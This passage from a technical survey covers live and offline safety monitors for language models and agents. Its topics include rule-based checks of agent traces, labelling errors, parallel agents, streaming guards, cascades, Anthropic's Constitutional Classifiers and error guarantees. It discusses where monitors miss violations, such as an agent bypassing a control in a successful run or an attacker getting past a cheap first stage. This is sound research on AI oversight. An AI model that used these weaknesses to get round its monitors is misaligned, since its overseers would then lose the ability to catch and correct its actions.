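The two teams also obtained very different results on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe by people. The five general rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues explained that most unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice, which leaves no sign in the sequence of actions. Xiao and colleagues caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of their alarms were correct. They wrote their rules from R-Judge's own list of risks, and their labeller could also search messages for text patterns. The difference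 shows how much a monitor can gain from rules written for a particular set of risks, but not whether those rules would work as well on records from elsewhere.

### How labelling errors accumulate

Alamdari and colleagues' guarantee that conclusive verdicts are correct holds only if the labeller is perfect. In the cooking game and the science experiments, most of their language models labelled 98% or 99% of facts correctly. In the delivery problem, every model labelled only 77% to 79% correctly. Model size made almost no difference there, possibly because the prompt asked about one action at a time, but some facts depended on what was already in the truck.

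Even 98% label accuracy is low for a long trace. If each event needs one label and errors are independent, the chance that all labels are correct after 100 events is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. But not every error affects a verdict, and how long an error matters depends on the rule.

Suppose the labeller mistakes 1% of ordinary events for an approval. Under the rule "once approved", a single mistake permits every later deletion of that object. If the agent deletes it after n events without approval, the monitor misses the violation with probability

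`1 − 0.99ⁿ`

Under the stricter rule, a revocation cancels an approval, so a false revocation can undo a false approval. If e is the chance of a false approval at each event and f the chance of a false revocation, the probability of a miss is

`e/(e + f) × (1 − (1 − e − f)ⁿ)`

The table uses 1% for both, and adds a rule under which an approval is valid for only ten events.

| Events before the unapproved deletion | Approval lasts for ever | Revocation cancels it | Approval lasts ten events |
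|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 9.6% |

After 1,000 events, the monitor for the stricter rule is no better than a coin toss. If the last genuine approval came 100 events ago, there is also a 43% chance that a false revocation has cancelled it, so the monitor blocks a permitted deletion. Making approvals expire limits how long a false one can do harm, but people must then approve actions more often.

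Under "once approved", a missed approval is less serious than a false one. If the labeller misses 1% of approvals, 1% of approved deletions cause a false alarm, however long the trace is. A designer who has to choose between the two errors should therefore make the labeller require strong evidence before it records an approval.

In practice, labelling errors are often systematic. Kekatos and colleagues checked their keyword labeller against hand-made labels for 54 tool names, and it classified 47 correctly. It makes the same mistake each time an agent uses one of the other seven. Because it confused "Slack" with "ack", it treated 595 calls that added or removed Slack users as approvals, and each of these calls switched off all five rules for the rest of the run. Correcting the labeller's keyword errors raised the share of successful attacks flagged in the Slack setting from 40% to 64%.

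Systematic errors are easier to find and correct than random ones. A developer can check a list of 54 tools by hand and let ordinary code label every call by its exact name. The developer then needs a language model only for facts that aren't clear from the name and arguments.

### Agents that run in parallel

All these monitors read a single sequence of events. When several agents work at the same time on different computers, there may be no such sequence. If two agents each perform ten actions without communicating, there are 184,756 ways to merge their logs while keeping each agent's actions in order. A rule about the order of events may hold in some of the merged logs and fail in others.

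Suppose a rule requires approval before an agent deletes a file. Agent A receives the approval, and agent B deletes the file. If the approval has the earlier timestamp, a combined log appears to satisfy the rule. But the computers' clocks may differ, and B may have acted without knowing about the approval.

*Causal order* does not require a common clock. One event comes before another if the same agent performed it earlier, if it sent a message that the other event received, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Events with no such connection are unordered. An event's causal past is the set of all events that come before it. Bollig's Causal Past Logic (2026) is a temporal logic for this setting.

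A causal version of the deletion rule allows B to delete the file only if the approval is in the causal past of the deletion. A monitor for "once approved" can check this without a central log. Each agent keeps one bit for the file, attaches it to every message it sends, and sets it to 1 when it receives a message with the bit set to 1. If A tells B about the approval, B's monitor permits the deletion. Otherwise it blocks the deletion, even if A received the approval an hour earlier.

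Revocations are harder to handle because B may learn from A that someone has approved the deletion and from C that someone has revoked the approval, without knowing which came later. To find out, the agents can attach a *vector clock* to each message. This is a list with one counter per agent, showing how many of that agent's events are in the message's causal past. If neither the approval nor the revocation is in the other's causal past, the clocks show that they are unordered, and the rule has to cover that case. For an irreversible action, it is safer for the revocation to take precedence.

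### Rules about what a text claims

Formal rules can also apply to prose if someone can state what the text must be consistent with. *RvLLM* (Zhang, Emma and colleagues, 2025) provides a language in which experts write rules about their own field. The software interprets the rules in the context of the model's answer, then checks for contradictions. If the rules imply something new, it queries the model about it.

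For example, suppose a model outputs that a is greater than b and b is greater than c. By an expert's rule, a must then be greater than c. The software queries the model on whether a is greater than c, and a "no" reveals a contradiction. The contradiction doesn't show which of the three answers is wrong, and a model that makes the same error consistently will pass.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on comparing numbers, solving inequalities and detecting violations of Singapore's Rapid Transit Systems Act. They report that it found errors in the output of various models. The transit law test is the closest to practical use, because an expert can write down the law's conditions in advance. As with tool calls, the result depends on a labelling step, in which software decides what a sentence claims before applying any rule. The follow-up questions also take extra model calls, so a live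 system would have to hold back the text until it had the answers.

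## What is lost compared with checking the finished output, and how are the two combined?

An offline check starts once the output is complete, and no release waits for its result. It can therefore use information and methods that a live monitor lacks:

- It has the ending, so it doesn't have to guess whether a reply that mentions an overdose goes on to explain prevention.
- It can read the output several times or backwards, which saves most of the memory needed for nested brackets.
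- It can compare the output with others, for instance two loan decisions on applicants who differ only in name.
- It can take minutes instead of milliseconds, long enough for a much larger model or a person to judge the output.

However, checking the finished output cannot stop an effect that has already happened. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) separates two tasks of a guard: deciding whether text breaks a policy and stopping the text before release. A check of the complete reply does the first, but if the user sees the text as the model writes it, the check may come too late for the second.

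This also affects when one monitor can replace another. Suppose a reply must not contain both a customer's name and the account number, so the monitor has to withhold the chunk that completes the pair. A monitor that runs faster might flag the same complete replies but react one chunk later. The two would be equivalent for checking finished replies, but in live use the faster one would let the user read both the name and the account number.

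A developer can hold back a whole chat reply and check it before release, but at 50 tokens per second, the user waits 10 seconds for a 500-token answer, plus the time for the check. Holding back the whole output rarely works for an agent, which usually needs the result of each tool call before it can continue.

### The same guard on complete and unfinished replies

Three teams have run the same guard, or two closely related ones, on the same replies in both ways. Li and colleagues did this with the ordinary classifiers they compared with their Streaming Content Monitor. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compares a streaming guard with a related one that reads complete replies. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests an activation monitor of the same name and a reimplementation of Kelp. The table shows F1 scores. The test data and the exact form of the score differ between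 rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Guard | Tested by | Complete replies | Streamed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | Li and colleagues | 96.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 classifier, 7 billion | Li and colleagues | 92.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Qwen Team | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| Kelp, on Llama's replies to WildGuard prompts | Garg and colleagues | 76.4 | 69.3 |
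| TRACE, on the same replies | Garg and colleagues | 79.4 | 78.9 |

ModernBERT and the Qwen2.5 classifier were trained only on complete replies, and they did worse on partial ones because they raised more false alarms. ModernBERT flagged 3% of benign replies when it read them whole and 9% when it ran after every token. Neither classifier missed more harmful replies when run this way, and the Qwen2.5 classifier missed fewer, 2% instead of 8%, because repeated checks gave it more chances to catch them.

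The 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor scored 97.5 on streamed replies, almost five points higher than the classifier of the same size that read complete replies. This is little evidence that seeing less text helps, because that classifier was probably an unusually weak baseline. Three smaller classifiers also beat it on complete replies.

For English replies, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored 1.9 to 2.8 points lower than the offline version, depending on the model's size. Some of this gap may come from the models' design rather than from missing text, because the streaming version also scored 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on users' prompts, which both versions read in full before classifying. The offline version reads a written policy and generates its verdict as text, while the streaming version adds a small classification layer to the model. The averages use the better of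 a strict and a loose setting for each test set, which raises both versions' scores.

Kelp's false alarm rate rose in all six combinations of generator and dataset that Garg and colleagues tested, for example from 3.0% to 8.4% in the combination in the table. TRACE avoids most of this increase through the way it adds up evidence. At each token it estimates a small additional risk q, and the total risk after t tokens is

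`R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t)`

R can never fall, so it crosses the alarm threshold during a reply if and only if its final value is above the threshold. Training compares this final value with the label of the complete reply, which penalises small risks that build up over a harmless reply. Long replies can still cause false alarms, as with the delay-k rule. On one of the two datasets, both TRACE and Kelp made most of their false alarms on the longest fifth of replies.

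A guard designed for streaming therefore lost between nothing and about seven points of F1 in these tests.

### What the ending contributes

Mistakes in reasoning are a harder test because a wrong step may look plausible until its consequences appear. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from three frontier models. Physicists and language models located the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight models then served as monitors, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written a third of the solutions.

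The monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 63.7% when they saw the complete solution and 61.4% when they saw it one step at a time, without the later steps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed, so guessing gives 50%. They identified the exact step of the first error in 26% of faulty solutions when they saw everything and in 20% when they went step by step.

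The average gap is small, but monitors differ widely. Judging step by step, Claude Fable 5 passed 97% of the sound solutions, but DeepSeek V4 Flash passed only 18% and would have interrupted almost every process. Yeadon and colleagues warn against treating the gap as an exact measure of what is lost by monitoring live. The step-by-step test hid the later text, but it also divided the solution into pieces and required many decisions instead of one.

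An offline check may also have access to the outcome. When the monitors received the correct answer, their balanced accuracy rose to 79.6%, and their detection rate for faulty solutions that ended in a wrong answer rose by 30 percentage points. But there was no evidence of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The researchers then gave seven of the monitors wrong answers labelled as verified. When the "verified" answer matched a solution's own wrong answer, flagging was 66 points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the monitor marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. Much of the benefit of knowing the outcome therefore came from comparing the solution's answer with the one provided. An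 offline reviewer of an agent could make the same mistake by approving a run because the task succeeded, even though the agent bypassed a control.

### Cascades

In a *cascade*, a monitor that needs little computation reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one. If the first stage costs c₁ per output, the second costs c₂, and the first stage passes on a share e of all outputs, the average cost is

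`c₁ + e × c₂`

If the first monitor uses 1 unit of computation per output and the stronger monitor uses 100, escalating 2% of outputs uses an average of 1 + 2 = 3 units, compared with 100 if the stronger monitor read everything. The average rises to 11 if 10% are escalated and 51 if 50% are. The first stage can have bounded memory, but the second needs the text, so other software has to keep the text until the first stage has cleared it.

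If both stages must agree before the system acts, their detection rates multiply. Suppose the first stage flags 95% of harmful outputs and the second confirms 90% of those. The cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 95%. False alarm rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage flags 2% of harmless outputs and the second confirms 5% of those, only 0.1% of harmless outputs cause an alarm. The first stage should therefore flag uncertain cases too, since a mistaken escalation only uses some computation, but the second stage never checks a harmful output that the first one missed.

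An attacker only has to get past the first stage, and there is a theoretical limit to how reliable a filter can be if it uses little compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that if time-lock puzzles exist (puzzles that take a set time to solve even with many computers at once), then for some language models, no filter that uses much less compute than the model can distinguish all harmful prompts from harmless ones.

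### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also led to 19 more refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that generation with three successors. The table shows each system's computation relative to the older system and the share of real traffic it refused.

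| System | Computation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| one classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 150 | 0.038% |
| cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| probe, followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two classifiers, the second uses about three times as much compute as the first and receives about 10% of the traffic. By the formula above, the cascade uses on average 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 times the compute of the first stage alone. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, matching the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. A stronger second stage would barely change the total, so further reductions in compute had to come from the first.

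The last system therefore replaces the first classifier with a *linear probe*, which multiplies the generator's activations by fixed weights and adds up the results. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. To keep a single odd token from triggering an escalation, the probe averages its scores over time. It was trained with the mean of the last 16 scores, but in operation it uses a running average that gives recent scores more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

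The developers tested this system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which it judged real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

The paper compares this 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own table shows a much smaller improvement, where the older generation refused 0.073% and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The large gain is in computation. A refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes.

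### When harmful outputs are rare

Researchers often test guards on data with a large share of harmful examples. In live traffic that share can be tiny, so most alarms can be false even if the guard is accurate.

Suppose 1 output in 100,000 is harmful, and a system catches 90% of harmful outputs with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Among 10 million outputs, the system flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

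A further check of the flagged outputs can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones, 81 harmful and 100 harmless outputs remain, so 45% of the alarms are correct. A person who needs two minutes per case could review them in six hours instead of 336. However, the assumed 1% may be optimistic, because the first monitor has already wrongly flagged these harmless outputs, and something in them may also cause errors in the further check.

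Rarity also makes it hard to find out what the system misses. In this example, it misses ten harmful outputs in 10 million, so a reviewer who reads 10,000 random unflagged outputs has about a 1% chance of finding one. Reviewing outputs that score just below the threshold is more efficient, as is feeding the system harmful examples and counting how many it catches. The first method misses harmful outputs with very low scores, and the second covers only the kinds of harm that someone thought to include.

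### Choosing which cases to pass on

The obvious cases to escalate are those in which the first stage has low confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for text and images that is wrong in 17.2% of cases. Escalating the half with the lowest confidence leaves an error rate of 5.5% on the rest. This implies an error rate of about 29% in the escalated half, which therefore contains 84% of the guard's mistakes. But if the second stage takes 100 times as much computation as the first, escalating half of the cases raises the average computation per case to 51 times that of the first stage alone.

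*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) objects that a probe's uncertainty doesn't show whether the second stage, a larger model, would do better. In one example, a probe correctly judged a medical note describing a wrist injury to be low-stakes, but a method based on uncertainty escalated it to the larger model, which got it wrong. In another, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe was confident but wrong, so the same method didn't escalate the request to the larger model, which would have judged it correctly.

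They therefore train a second probe to predict the benefit of escalation,

`probability the larger model gives the right label − probability the probe gives it`

The right label is known only in training, so in live use the second probe estimates this difference from the generator's activations. For the medical note, the true difference was −0.95, and the second probe's estimate of −0.66 was low enough to prevent the escalation.

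On four datasets of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, with at most 35% of cases going to a 27-billion-parameter model, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating the most uncertain cases. It also suits live monitoring better because it compares each input with a fixed threshold as the input arrives. The older method ranked a batch of inputs, 128 in these experiments, and escalated a fixed number of them, so it could not decide on an input until the batch was complete.

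### Guarantees for a cascade

Pona and colleagues choose the threshold on held-out examples and can guarantee one of two limits. The first is a budget for the share of inputs escalated to the larger model, which their experiments guarantee with 90% confidence. The second is a limit on the error rate, which the method meets with as few escalations as it can. If no threshold meets the error limit, the method returns none, whereas a budget can always be met by never escalating. Like the guarantees for a single threshold, both assume that live inputs resemble the held-out examples.

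When a cascade makes too many errors, its developer also needs to know which stage causes them. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) study cascades in which each model either answers a question or passes it on. They measure each stage's errors as a share of all questions. If a stage answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate on the questions it answers is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the cascade's total error rate. Because at most one stage answers each question, the stages' contributions sum to the total, so a developer can set a limit on the total and divide it among the stages.

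Each stage must then pass the test Schirmer and colleagues use for false alarms. If there are m errors on n held-out questions, (m + 1) / (n + 1) must not exceed the stage's budget.

The main experiments allowed a total error rate of 45%, although the largest model alone got only 12% of the questions wrong on one of the three benchmarks. The experiments show that the accounting works but don't demonstrate a strict guarantee. The guarantee also excludes questions on which no stage was confident enough, so the system's wrong answers to these don't count toward the guaranteed error rate.

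Applying the same test to a safety monitor would take a lot of data. If 1 output in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that releases everything already has an error rate of 1 in 100,000. To be certified at a rate of 1 in a million, which corresponds to catching 90% of harmful outputs, a monitor would have to make no errors on at least 999,999 labelled outputs.

Schirmer and colleagues take a more practical approach, which is to calibrate on harmful examples alone and limit the share that the monitor misses. As few as 49 examples are then enough to certify a limit of 2%, provided the monitor catches them all. Schirmer and colleagues found that a low limit on misses brings many false alarms. This is a serious drawback for a single monitor, but in a cascade, a false alarm in the first stage only leads to a second check. If the first stage misses at most 2% of harmful outputs and the second wrongly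 clears at most 3%, the cascade misses at most 5%.

### When each stage runs

Amazon's Bedrock service lets developers choose between inline and asynchronous filtering, and a cascade can use both. The first stage can check everything inline, so that only escalated output has to wait for the second. If the first stage escalates 2% of replies and the stronger check takes two seconds, only those 2% wait the extra two seconds. An asynchronous second stage removes that delay too, but its verdict may come too late. Waiting is safer for irreversible actions, while a later check may be enough for a draft that a person will read before using.

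The system can also correct the output instead of ending it. The Qwen Team tested its streaming guard in software that holds back 40 tokens. When the guard flags something, the software discards the unsafe passage and steers the model towards a safer one, with up to five attempts. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of a small model's replies judged safe by a larger model from the same family rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The corrections made the user wait an average of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second.

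With agents, an early alarm can leave time for a slower check. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer, which raises an alarm when it predicts that a run will fail. With a limit of 10% on false alarms, the monitor flagged 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. If each step takes ten seconds, a larger model or a person has about five minutes to decide whether to stop the run. With a limit of 20%, the monitor flagged 15.9% of successful runs and caught 60.6% of failures, so a check of the finished run would still have to find about two-fifths of the failures.

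### Using offline judges to train live monitors

An offline guard can also improve a live one by supplying its training labels. The Qwen Team needed to find the token at which each unsafe reply in its training data became unsafe. Several language models wrote continuations for every prefix of a reply, and the offline version of Qwen3Guard judged the completed texts. A prefix became a candidate if the guard judged at least 85% of its completed texts unsafe or controversial. This is a statistical version of a bad prefix, based on most sampled continuations instead of all possible ones.

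Language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, so the method could label a token unsafe too early. To prevent this, another model had to confirm that the prefix was unsafe on its own. The method then labelled all tokens from the first confirmed prefix onwards as unsafe.

In a test on 813 replies, people marked the sentence where the unsafe content began, and the streaming guard's first flag fell in that sentence 86% of the time. Fang and colleagues found that the guard tended to stop before the first unsafe token. The two results may be compatible, since a flag at the start of the right sentence counts as correct in the first test but premature in the second.

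The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system learned from a larger classifier's scores for complete exchanges, which do not show where the harm begins. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 50%, and the monitor would interrupt many harmless replies. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe already rated as most harmful. The shared opening then has little influence on training, so the score can stay low until the harmful part begins.
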